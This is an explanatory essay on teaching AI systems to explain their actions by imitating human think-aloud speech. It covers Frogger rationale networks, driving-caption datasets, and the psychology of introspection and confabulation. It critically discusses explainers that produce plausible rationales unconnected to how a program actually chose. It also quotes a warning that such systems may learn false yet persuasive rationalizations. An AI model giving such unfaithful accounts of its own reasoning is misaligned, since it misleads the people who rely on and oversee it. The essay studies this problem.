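# Teaching machines to explain themselves by imitating people who think aloud

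## Learning to narrate from people who think aloud

Some computer systems describe their own behaviour in ordinary language. For example, a game-playing program prints a sentence about why its character just jumped, or a self-driving car shows its passenger a message that it is slowing down because the light is red. One way to build such a system is to record people talking while they do the task, then train a neural network to produce similar words in similar situations. This approach uses imitation learning, which trains systems to reproduce recorded demonstrations, to pursue the aim of explainable AI, a field that tries to make the decisions of opaque models understandable to people.

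*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) introduced a small version of this approach for the arcade game Frogger, with a network that learned to comment on a game-playing program's moves "as if a human had performed the behavior". In 2025, ByteDance's Seed team built *Game-TARS*, a general game-playing system, partly from recordings of players who spoke their thoughts as they played. *Narration* is the general term for any words that a person or system produces about its own behaviour. But a machine's narration can match a person's word for word even when the processes that produced them have little in common.

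### Four kinds of words about one move

In Frogger, a frog starts at the bottom of the screen, crosses a road full of cars, and then crosses a river by hopping from log to log. It can go one step up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. If the player presses "left" while the frog is riding a log, a dataset could pair that keypress with at least four kinds of words.

A player who says "that one's late, no, left, left" may be talking while deciding. This is a think-aloud report, which is what a person says during a task when asked to voice thoughts as they come. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, collected such reports from 64 people playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions in which players have to work out both the rules and the goal. They wanted the speech because keypresses alone are ambiguous. A player who keeps pushing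 the same object may be running an experiment, carrying out a solution, or sticking to a mistaken belief. The speech only partly resolves this ambiguity. Some players marked a discovery with only an interjection, so Liu and colleagues had to infer what those players had understood from what they did next.

The player may instead explain a move just after making it, which makes the explanation a retrospective report. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) built a version of Frogger that paused for ten seconds after every move, switched on the microphone and asked the player to explain the move. They call this a think-aloud protocol, but players began explaining only after the move was over and they had seen where the frog landed. Players could also edit the transcript. The resulting sentences are much tidier than live speech. After training on such material,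 the network produced "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log", which states an action and then its purpose.

Commentary for an audience is less closely tied to the player's decisions. For *Towards Automated Let's Play Commentary*, Guzdial, Shah and Riedl (2018) watched hours of "Let's Play" videos, in which people stream their own play and talk over it. The players mostly reacted to the game. Storytelling was the next most common kind of talk, and one streamer invented a life story in which he was born without a face at the age of six. Some players acted a character or whispered nonsense to relax their viewers. Streamers have to talk almost constantly to hold an audience, even though often nothing in the game is worth talking about. Even a remark about the frog may be a joke or a lesson for viewers that played no part in the decision to press "left". This material is attractive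 because there is so much of it. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) point to millions of hours of video in which people talk while they act, but acknowledge that the plans are mixed with requests to subscribe to the channel.

Finally, an onlooker may watch the recording and write a caption, such as "the frog moves left because the next log is close." A large example is BDD-X, a dataset covering more than 26,000 driving actions, which Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. They showed dashcam videos to paid online workers, who could pause and rewind. The workers imagined themselves as driving instructors and typed what the driver did in one box and why in another. The workers had only the video, so the reasons they gave are guesses. Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze (2023), in *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*,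 conclude that such captions give no insight into the driver's real decision-making.

The obvious remedy is to have the driver talk. In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (2022), an expert instructor voiced his thoughts as he drove around London. The SAX dataset that Kühn and colleagues used also contains live commentary from drivers, but its training sentences are closer to captions than to live speech. Annotators combined the commentary with their own judgement of which road users had influenced the driver, and the project then turned the resulting labels into standardised sentences with a total vocabulary of 34 words.

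Developers can also ask a language model to add an invented reason before each action in a recording of silent play, so that the file looks like a record of someone thinking and then acting. *Game-TARS* argues against this, citing earlier work, on the ground that nobody can accurately reconstruct a player's real-time thoughts afterwards. So a reader cannot tell from a sentence's position in a training file whether or when a person had that thought.

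### Training on the next word

Imitation learning starts from trajectories, each a step-by-step recording of one attempt at a task. When a Frogger player thinks aloud, each step contains an observation (where the cars, logs and frog are), an action, and any utterance. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, ignores the utterances. It trains a policy, the part of a system that maps observations to actions, to predict the player's action from the observation. Training repeatedly compares the policy's prediction with the player's action and adjusts the network's weights to make the player's action more probable.

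Words work the same way, one at a time. Write $s$ for the state (the situation as the system represents it), $a$ for the action and $w_1, \dots, w_K$ for the words of the player's sentence. For a network that explains an action already taken, training minimises the loss

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}, s, a)$$

summed over all the recorded sentences. Say the player's sentence has got as far as "so I can jump onto the next". If the network gives the word "log" a probability of 0.5, that word adds about 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.05 it adds about 3.0. Training pushes the total down. Afterwards the network can write sentences with no player present, by choosing a likely word, appending it, and predicting the next one. For a network that writes its words before the action, $a$ simply drops out of the formula.

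A word lowers this loss if a person was likely to say it at that point. The loss doesn't depend on how the game-playing program picked its move. If another program made the same moves for entirely different reasons, the trained network would still produce the same explanations.

Developers can add a training term that ties the words to the program. Kim and colleagues did so with a driving system whose controller computes an attention map, a set of weights over regions of the camera image. In one version, training penalised the explaining network when its own attention map differed from the controller's. This gives the words some connection to what drove the car. The target sentences were still the onlookers' captions, because no human can supply a true record of "what the vehicle controller was thinking". Kim and colleagues report that the alignment generally improved the explanations, meaning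 that the output came closer to those captions.

Scores that count overlapping words have a similar limitation. Kühn and colleagues trained the same design on both driving datasets and scored the "because" half of each sentence with BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference text. The score was 0.33% on the onlookers' captions and 41.11% on SAX, the live commentary. This gap probably reflects how easy the sentences were to copy more than whose reasons they were. A network trained on SAX has 34 words to choose from, in fixed sentence patterns, so it will match the reference far more often than one trained on the captions, which are free text with 1,668 different words in the explanations alone. Kühn and colleagues give SAX's more realistic explanations as one possible reason for the gap.

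### Words after the action and words before it

Designers can connect the words to the action in two ways. In an *act-then-explain* system, a policy chooses the action, and a separate model takes the state and the chosen action and produces words:

$$p(\text{words} \mid \text{state}, \text{action})$$

```
state ───> policy ───> action ───> game
  │                      │
  └────> explainer <─────┘
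             │
             └───> words ───> reader
```

The output is a rationale, a narration of why a person might have taken that action. The Frogger systems take this form. The explainer works with any game-playing program whose states and actions can be written as a string of symbols, but it has no access to anything else about the program.

In a *think-then-act* system, the words come first and feed into the choice:

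$$p(\text{words} \mid \text{state}) \times p(\text{action} \mid \text{state}, \text{words})$$

```
state ───> thought generator ───> words ───> reader
  │                                 │
  └────> action generator <─────────┘
             │
             └───> action ───> game
```

When such a system learns its words from demonstrations, those words are cloned thoughts. Hu and Clune trained a system of this form, although their "human" thoughts came from a rule-based solver whose internal states they translated into English. *Game-TARS* does both jobs with a single policy that generates reasoning and then an action. Language models follow the same order when they write a chain of thought before an answer. The choice of whether to explain before or after deciding also arises outside games. *e-SNLI* (2018), which trained networks to judge how one sentence bears on another, tried both "PredictAndExplain"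 and "ExplainThenPredict", and called ExplainThenPredict the more natural approach.

A log of words and actions cannot, by itself, reveal which kind of system produced it. Probability theory allows one to split the same joint distribution either way:

$$p(a \mid s)\, p(w \mid s, a) = p(w \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, w)$$

At one spot in the river, a system might move left 60% of the time, always with the words "the next log is close", and stay put 40% of the time, always with "the next log is too far". Either an act-then-explain frog or a think-then-act frog could produce this record, but they would respond differently if someone replaced the words with "the next log is too far" every time. The act-then-explain frog would still move left 60% of the time because its words don't affect its moves, while a think-then-act frog that relies on its words would always stay put.

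The action generator may not rely on the words, because it also receives the state. If the state is enough to predict the demonstrator's move, the network can reach a low loss without using the words. In that case $p(a \mid s, w)$ equals $p(a \mid s)$, and the thought has no effect on the action even though it came first. Putting the words before the action makes it possible for them to influence it, but only a test on the trained system can show whether they do.

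### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a human reader, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the behaviour. People tend to confuse the two when they call an explanation good. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

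An explanation of a move in Frogger can be plausible without being faithful to how the program chose it. Ehsan and colleagues found that a simple learning program could play well using only a seven-by-seven window of squares. The program keeps a table of the future reward it can expect from each action in each situation, and takes the action with the highest value. One version of their explainer, by contrast, received the whole board. If that explainer were paired with this program, it might write that the frog moved left because the logs near the top would not arrive in time. The sentence is sensible and may well be true of the logs. But if the window is centred on the frog, it reaches three squares in each direction, so logs five rows up are missing from the program's table and cannot have affected the choice. An explanation can also be faithful but unhelpful. "The action had the highest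 Q value given this state", an example from the 2017 Frogger work by Ehsan and colleagues, is accurate about such a program, but a layperson would learn almost nothing from it.

Asking readers whether they find a narration convincing will not catch the error about the logs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because people can't judge faithfulness without knowing how the model works, and anyone who already knew that would not need the explanation. To illustrate the harm, they describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with persuasive reasons that have nothing to do with how the model reached it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) reports that most evaluations of large language models' explanations of their own answers have still focused on plausibility.

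Copying people's words may make a system's behaviour sound understandable without making it so, for two reasons. First, players may misdescribe their own decisions, so the network learns from faulty accounts. Second, even a perfect account of why a person moved left explains only that person's decision, and a network can learn to repeat it after making its own decision in some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg single out explainers trained on human-written explanations as having no guarantee of faithfulness, a criticism that applies directly to act-then-explain systems. Think-then-act systems have a better chance of being faithful because their words can at least influence the decision, but Hu and Clune themselves warn that a system trained this way could pick up the human habit of "providing false yet persuasive rationalizations".

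## What people's spoken thoughts reveal about their decisions

Psychologists disagree about how accurately people describe their own decisions. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people who explain their own behaviour mostly infer a plausible cause, much as a stranger would. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, answered that people can report their thoughts accurately if asked soon enough about thoughts they actually had. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is mostly about what caused a choice, while Ericsson and Simon defend reports of what was on a person's mind while choosing.

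### Saying what is already in mind

In Ericsson and Simon's simple model of memory, short-term memory holds what a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items. Long-term memory holds far more, but a person has to bring an item back into short-term memory before reporting it. When someone thinks aloud, the words come from short-term memory. Saying a thought that is already there takes little extra work, so the words should match the thought and the thinking should continue as before.

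Multiplying 17 by 45 in your head produces several such thoughts. You hold a carried 3, then the intermediate product 315, and finally 765, and you could say any of them aloud. Adding 3 and 4 produces almost none, because an adult remembers that the answer is 7 and so has no steps to describe.

Ericsson and Simon sort spoken reports into three levels, by how much work it takes to put the thought into words. At Level 1 the thought is already in words, as when someone mutters the digits of a sum. At Level 2 the thought is non-verbal, such as a picture, and the speaker has to find words for it. Someone solving a sliding-tile puzzle might imagine a tile moving and say "move 7 up". Finding the words can slow people down, and they may leave thoughts unsaid when the task gets demanding, but Ericsson and Simon expect the thinking to follow much the same course.

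At Level 3, the speaker has to do more than put a thought into words. They may have to pick out thoughts of a requested kind, as in Ericsson and Simon's example of commentary driving, in which drivers report every hazard they notice. They may also have to work out something they weren't attending to, such as a motive. This extra work brings new material into short-term memory, which can change what they think next.

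The argument for accuracy therefore applies only to Levels 1 and 2, and even those reports may be incomplete. Short-term memory records steps that last a second or two, but recognising a familiar pattern can take as little as a twentieth of a second and leaves no intermediate steps to report. Ericsson and Simon later expanded the account into a book, *Protocol Analysis*. In *Protocol analysis as a tool for behavior analysis*, Austin and Delaney (1998) credit the book with specifying when such reports may be reliable and valid.

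### Speaking and explaining

If the account is right, thinking aloud should have little effect on performance, while explaining should change it. Ericsson and Simon review experiments on both. In one by Karpf (1973), 40 people thought aloud and 20 stayed silent while working out which feature, such as size or colour, distinguished the correct letter in each pair. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer.

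Asking for reasons had a different effect in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Gagné and Smith (1962) made some players state a reason for each move while they practised on small stacks. Those players then solved a six-disc puzzle in far fewer moves and less time than players who had given no reasons during practice. Wilder and Harvey (1971) repeated the experiment and added a group who gave their reasons silently. They did as well as the players who spoke. The benefit apparently came from having to find a reason, probably because this made people plan.

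Players who justify every move while being recorded for training data may play differently from usual. This is a concern for the Frogger procedure of Ehsan and colleagues, who asked for an explanation after each move. Ericsson and Simon also note that people told only to think aloud generally don't mention their motives or reasons. If a training set is full of "because" clauses, they probably came from people who were required to give reasons.

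*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared speaking during a task with working silently. Reporting is "reactive" if it changes performance. Plain thinking aloud had an effect on performance of r = −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1, which was not distinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked silently. Every kind of speaking tended to make tasks take longer.

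The meta-analysis supports the distinction between speaking and explaining, but it has two limitations. An average near zero can hide tasks on which speaking does matter, and individual experiments have found such tasks. In one, thinking aloud changed people's accuracy at simple addition and at choosing between two gambles. Also, the studies measured only whether speaking changed performance, and a person can perform just as well while leaving out half of what they thought.

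### The Game of 24

In the largest recent test, *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24. The player must combine four numbers into 24 using basic arithmetic. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, a player can multiply all four. Another 60 people played without being asked to think aloud. Each participant had three minutes for each of ten problems.

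The talkers solved 49% of the problems, and the silent group solved 53% of the same ones. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067), and with only 60 silent players, speaking may still have slightly reduced accuracy. The talkers were also slower, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7. But speaking didn't seem to change which problems people found hard. The correlation in problem difficulty between talkers and silent players was 0.79, close to the 0.83 that Wurgaft and colleagues found between two halves of the talkers. If speaking had made people solve the problems differently, some would probably have become easier and others harder.

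People solved only 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the rest. Of the people who failed a division problem, 47% had never tried dividing, as far as their recorded speech shows. They may sometimes have considered it without saying so. But if the speech is roughly complete, many players failed because division never occurred to them, and their final answers alone would not have shown whether the cause was that or bad arithmetic.

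Until recently, few people had the resources to study speech like this in bulk. Two researchers took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 attempts by hand, turning each transcript into a map of the steps the player tried. A language model coded all 4,947 usable attempts in under two hours for $74. The model agreed with the human coders less than they agreed with each other, so its maps are a rough guide to any one person's search.

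Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of their 6,400 attempts because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the game, even though their software detected when participants were quiet and prompted them to say more. The Game of 24 is a favourable case because people do this kind of arithmetic slowly and largely in words, so a fast visual game should yield fewer relevant transcripts.

### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

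None of this shows that people know why they chose something. Nisbett and Wilson argue that they mostly don't. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

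People also fail to notice that words influenced them, even when they can still remember the words. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon", then asked them to name a detergent. Across eight sets of words, the pairs raised the average chance of a related answer, such as "Tide", from about 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide."

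The next premise is that people say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from a novel, in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact.

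An older experiment by Maier (1931) shows both mistakes. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to put a weight on a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When questioned persistently, just under a third said that the moving cord had helped. Maier showed some people a useless hint first, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited that hint and denied that the real one had helped.

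People can be wrong about what influenced them and still know more about it than an outsider would, so the claim that they have no special insight depends on comparing them with outsiders. Nisbett and Bellows had women read a job applicant's file and rate her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Separate observers, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect a person's judgement.

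| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The participants' reports closely matched the observers' guesses on all four ratings, but matched the real effects only for intelligence. Even there the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to both groups using the same general beliefs about what affects people's judgements. Everybody knows that good academic credentials make someone seem intelligent, so a participant can report that influence correctly without having noticed it. They conclude that a report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

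The match with observers removes a reason to assume that participants had inside knowledge, but it doesn't prove that they lacked it. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each is based on averages for only five details. Averaging can hide accurate individuals, too. If the coffee spill made one woman like the applicant less and another like the applicant more, both could report this correctly and the group average would still show no effect. Critics later reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and reported clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

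Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions about what would influence participants were no better than the participants' reports. They accept that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, which is close to what Ericsson and Simon's account of thinking aloud requires.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

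In the stockings study, the evidence for false explanations comes from the pattern across the whole group, because any one shopper might really have felt a difference. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect false explanations from individuals. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces, one pair at a time, and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

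Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. The figure was at most 26% when it included those who said in a later interview that they had noticed. Even when people could look for as long as they liked at two faces that were not very alike, they noticed no more than 27% of swaps at the time. Hall (2010) reports in *Magic at the Marketplace* that people detected no more than a third of swaps between jams or between teas, and no more than half even for pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

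Some participants explained the swapped choice by pointing to a feature that only the wrong face had. A man who had picked a blonde woman but was shown a dark-haired one might say he chose her for her dark hair. He can't have been remembering his reason, because the woman he picked was blonde. This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons.

Johansson told The Digest, in a report on The Psychologist's website, that the interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants saw the swap but were too polite to mention it. Other participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph now in front of them. Johansson and colleagues treat those as clear cases of truthful report, so memory of the real choice sometimes remained after the swap.

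The two sets of explanations were similar, which is the more worrying result for someone assembling a dataset. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference between the sets in emotion, detail or confidence. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but still in only 5% of reports. A developer therefore can't expect to remove confabulations by keeping only the confident, detailed explanations.

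Johansson and colleagues establish that people can give a normal-sounding reason without remembering one. Their experiment doesn't measure how often people confabulate in ordinary life. Holding a photograph they have supposedly just chosen gives people strong evidence about what they chose, and outside the laboratory that evidence is nearly always correct.

### Asking "why?" after the fact

One objection to these experiments is that they ask people why they did something only after they have done it. Ericsson and Simon argue that people often never attended to the information they would need to answer such questions. The shoppers weren't thinking about where the stockings lay, so they had no memory of position and had to infer an answer.

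I think this reply works as a defence of thinking aloud, but an accurate report of a person's thoughts can still be a poor account of what caused the decision. Asking sooner won't fix this, because Nisbett and Wilson often asked their questions within seconds of the choice. Suppose a shopper had thought aloud while choosing stockings and said "this pair feels softer, I'll take it". That could be an accurate record of what was on her mind and still leave out the position of the stockings, which had a large effect on the choice.

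Better questioning may help somewhat. In an older line of experiments, a researcher said "uh huh" or "good" whenever a participant used a certain kind of word, such as a plural noun, and participants gradually used more words of that kind. Early investigators thought participants were unaware of this influence. Later ones questioned participants at greater length and reported that everyone who had learned the pattern was aware of it. However, Nisbett and Wilson point out that long questioning can put an idea into someone's head. They also think awareness is unsurprising here, since the "uh huh" was an obvious cause and nearly the only thing happening in the room. In a version that disguised the connection, participants reported no awareness even under extensive questioning.

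### Whether the words add anything to the behaviour

A more practical test is whether spoken thoughts help predict what a person will do. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* with 72 people who talked through their reasoning before each of 19 choices between risky options.

Choices alone often fit several explanations. Someone who takes a guaranteed £450 over a coin flip for £1,000 may value each extra pound less as her winnings grow, or she may follow a rule of always taking the sure thing. If she says "I just want to know I'm getting something", the rule looks more likely.

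Xie and colleagues had a language model write small programs that might describe how each person chose. They gave the model some of the person's choices, either alone or together with what the person had said. They then scored each program on ten choices withheld from the model, using a measure that penalises needless complexity. Programs written with the help of speech scored better on average, and the improvement was statistically significant, but it appeared in only 59.7% of participants.

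For 69.4% of participants, giving the language model their speech also changed which family the best program belonged to. The most common change was from programs that directly compare the values of the two options to programs that first combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each option.

The better predictions are evidence that the words carry information. Xie and colleagues used the same ten choices to pick the winning program and to score it, so the scores probably overstate how well the programs would do on new choices. They did this in both conditions, so the comparison is still fair. The 69.4% is harder to interpret because the search involves chance, and they don't report how often the winning family would change if they repeated the search on the same choices without speech. Some of the switching may therefore be noise.

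Spoken thoughts can also help predict a choice without describing how the person made it. Someone who always says "I like safe bets" reveals a preference that helps with prediction, whether or not that thought plays any part in a particular choice. An earlier experiment also found that speaking changed people's accuracy on some tasks, including choosing between gambles, so the programs may describe only how people choose while talking.

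### An expert with little to report

Developers would most like to copy the decisions of skilled players, but these players may be the least able to explain them. A beginner at Frogger watches the next log, judges whether it will arrive in time, and can say so. After thousands of games, the same player just sees the logs and presses left. With enough practice, a process typically becomes about ten times faster, and Ericsson and Simon argue that its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, so people can no longer report them. They compare this to a computer running a compiled program instead of interpreting it line by line.

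They would expect this player's think-aloud report to be very sketchy, with more remarks about how things are going and fewer about the logs. Talking shouldn't disturb her play, because she isn't searching for words to describe steps that never reach her attention. There is little direct evidence for this. Ericsson and Simon mention a study of mental multiplication by Dansereau (1969), in which two of the faster participants, after more practice, said only the original problem and the intermediate results aloud. Both felt that saying everything interfered with remembering.

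A developer who wants more words from a player could stop the game and ask why she went left. She would probably answer easily, "So I can get onto the next log." That may well be the right strategy, and it may be how she learned to play. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people describe their decisions well when they have learned explicit rules for making them, as mechanics have for diagnosing cars. But she could give the same answer without remembering this move, by looking at the screen and recalling the rule, and so could an experienced onlooker.

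Repeatedly telling a Frogger expert to keep talking carries a similar risk. A quiet player in the Game of 24 usually has some unspoken arithmetic to report, but the Frogger expert may have nothing, and if someone insists, she will have to observe herself and make something up. "Left, up, wait" may be the most accurate report she can give. She is more likely to say more when the game does something unfamiliar and she has to stop and work it out, so a dataset of honest expert speech would probably have long silences and most of its words around unusual moments.

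### Which reports earn trust

The remarks most likely to reveal a person's decisions are unprompted ones, made during a task, about something specific that the person is attending to. Ericsson and Simon show why prompting matters by comparing ways to find out whether someone had a particular subgoal. If a researcher asks a Frogger player, "Were you aiming for the far log?", she can say yes without remembering anything. If the researcher asks what she was aiming for and she names the far log, that is better evidence, though the question implies that she should have been aiming for something. A remark she made on her own while playing, such as "far log, far log", is better evidence still.

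A report made shortly afterwards can also be useful if the episode was brief and the researcher asks what the person was thinking on that occasion. Some of the thoughts will still be in short-term memory, and those can help the person recall others. Answers to questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" at the end of a long session are much less reliable. By then a player has forgotten most individual moves and confuses similar ones, so she may fill in the answer with general ideas about how people should play. If the researcher asks what she *would* have done in some other situation, she has to make a prediction, and she may have no relevant memory to base it on.

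Even a good think-aloud report needs checking against other evidence, such as what the player does next. If she says she is heading for the far log and then takes an awkward route that makes sense only if she is, she probably did have that goal. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers suggests another check. Experienced onlookers could guess what the player is thinking, to test whether her own words predict her next moves better than their guesses do.

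People's explanations of why they did something deserve the least trust when the true cause could be something they rarely notice or would find silly, such as an object's position in a row. A Frogger player, for example, might have a habit of drifting left after a near miss. She would probably never mention it while playing, and if someone asked her about the move afterwards, she would talk about the logs.

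## Rationales: explanations produced after the action

The Frogger explainers came from a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology that included Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl. In 2017 Ehsan and colleagues started from a view close to Nisbett and Wilson's, that people pressed for a reason sometimes make up a plausible one on the spot. Listeners still accept it as some insight into the other person's mind. Ehsan and colleagues proposed giving machines the same ability and called it "AI rationalization". Their 2019 study explains that they later switched to "rationale" partly because "rationalization" suggests making excuses.

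### Twelve players and a grammar

For the 2017 study, 12 people on three continents recorded themselves playing Frogger while thinking aloud. They uploaded the videos to a transcription service and then matched their remarks to particular moves, which produced 225 action-utterance pairs. That is very little data for a neural network. It is also hard to grade a network's explanations by comparing them with the players' remarks, because a good explanation can be worded completely differently from the player's.

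Ehsan and colleagues got around both problems by writing a grammar, a set of rules that generates sentences resembling the players' remarks. Which rule applies depends on the situation before the move, the move itself, and the situation afterwards. For example, if the square ahead was empty, the frog moved up, and nothing hit it, one rule might produce "I moved up because the road was clear", along with some variants. The researchers ran the grammar on every possible combination of situation and move on a map and set aside 20% of the examples under each rule for testing. They duplicated the rest until each rule had 1,000 training examples, and blanked out 30% of the map's rows at random to make the network less likely to memorise boards.

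They then trained an encoder–decoder, a type of network that researchers had mostly used for translation and dialogue. The encoder compresses the board and the move, written as a string of symbols, into a list of numbers. The decoder turns those numbers into words, one at a time, and an attention mechanism sets how much each part of the input influences the next word.

The grammar also made it possible to score the results. Suppose the network writes "I moved up since the road was clear." The scoring program uses the word-overlap measure BLEU to find the most similar sentence the grammar can produce. If the rule behind that sentence is also the rule behind the test example, the network's sentence counts as correct. Ehsan and colleagues discarded sentences whose best BLEU score was below 0.7, so that garbled output couldn't match a rule by luck. They don't say whether discarded sentences counted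 as errors. If these sentences were left out of the count, the real accuracy was lower than the reported one.

| Share of road and river filled with cars and logs | Network | Always using the most common rule | Random sentence from the grammar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0.777 | 0.168 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.00 |

The network learned which kind of remark suits which kind of event. But "accuracy" here means agreement with rules the researchers wrote, and Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the network's task amounts to reproducing the grammar. A score of 0.80 doesn't show why a player moved, let alone why a program did. The network's input also included the situation after the move, so its sentences could draw on an outcome that nobody could have known for certain when choosing the move.

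### Three robots with identical moves

The second half of the 2017 study tested whether people liked the explanations. Fifty-three adults imagined that they were stuck inside a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch their food across a dangerous landscape. The videos they watched showed the game Frogger with new artwork. Each of three robots succeeded in one video and failed in another. The robots behaved identically, but one gave rationales, such as a remark about waiting patiently for a break in the boulders. Another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third showed the numerical values of its options.

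The participants ranked the robots by how satisfying their expressions were. The robot that gave rationales ranked first, significantly ahead of the one that announced its moves (p = 0.0059), and the one that gave numbers ranked last. One participant said the rationales let them "get into" the robot's mind. Another said the robot felt like a friend. A few disagreed, including one who complained that it talked too much.

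All three robots made the same moves, so the ranking can't reflect differences in competence. Satisfaction is also reasonable to measure if the aim is pleasant company. But the participant felt they had got into the robot's mind after reading sentences from a network that reproduced a grammar of other people's remarks. Ehsan and colleagues suggested a follow-up that would add more and more errors to the rationalizations to see when people's confidence fell.

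### Real speech from 60 players

By 2019 the group had replaced the grammar with real speech. Sixty people played the version of Frogger that paused after each move, and a speech-to-text program transcribed what they said. The sessions averaged about 36 minutes and yielded more than 2,000 explained moves. Ehsan and colleagues designed the interface so that no one would have to clean the data by hand before training.

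The players explained moves they had already made, so these are brief retrospective reports, and some are further from the moment of choice than the ten-second pause suggests. When players repeated a move, they could press a "redo" button to reuse their last explanation. After the game, when they knew how it had turned out, they stepped through a full replay and could edit any of their explanations.

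The network copied the transcripts closely, apparently including their mistakes. In one of its rationales, the frog jumped off a log to "make sure that the laws are aligned", and another expresses concern about what happens "if the law goes to the right of the screen". The most likely source is speech-recognition software that transcribed "log" as "law". Repeating the "laws" lowered the loss because they were in the training sentences.

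### A small window or the whole board

Ehsan and colleagues trained two versions of the explainer. The focused-view version received only the seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, which was as much of the board as their game-playing program needed to play well. The complete-view version received the whole board, but each square had a 20% chance of being replaced by a dummy value so that the network would consider every part of the screen. The two versions differed in both window size and noise, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

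The two explainers' styles differed noticeably. For one move to the right, the focused-view explainer's rationale was that there were cars to the left and in front, so it "needed to move to the right to avoid them". The complete-view explainer's rationale was that it had moved right "to be more centered", which would leave more time to react to cars from either side.

Ehsan and Riedl (2020) say in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, a later review of this work, that the focused view reflects what the game-playing program considers, while they expected the complete view to draw on information that the program does not consider. The focused view is therefore the more faithful design, in the limited sense that the explainer and the program have the same input. Even that link is weak, because the players who supplied the training sentences could see the whole screen, so the focused-view explainer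 may have learned to mention things outside its window.

### What the raters preferred

In the first user study, 128 people watched five short videos, each showing one move with three explanations. One came from the network, one was the human explanation that three researchers agreed was the best in the collection for that move, and one was a human explanation picked at random. Half the participants saw focused-view rationales and half saw complete-view ones. They rated how much each explanation gave them confidence in the character, seemed human, justified the action, and helped them understand "why the agent behaved as it did".

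The network's rationales beat the random ones on all four ratings and fell short of the best human ones. Ehsan and colleagues admit that the random baseline is easy to beat, so beating it shows only that the rationales aren't nonsense. A random sentence often describes the wrong part of the game, so readers could reject it by looking at the screen. The study also covered only five moves, though it had many raters.

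Participants' comments suggest that some of them judged understanding by asking whether the reasons given were, in one participant's words, "the same reasons I would [give] for this action". That question directly tests plausibility, and a rater can answer it without knowing anything about how the player chose the move.

In the second study, 65 other people compared the two kinds of rationale for the same moves, but the counts on each question add up to 63.

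| Question | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---:|---:|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
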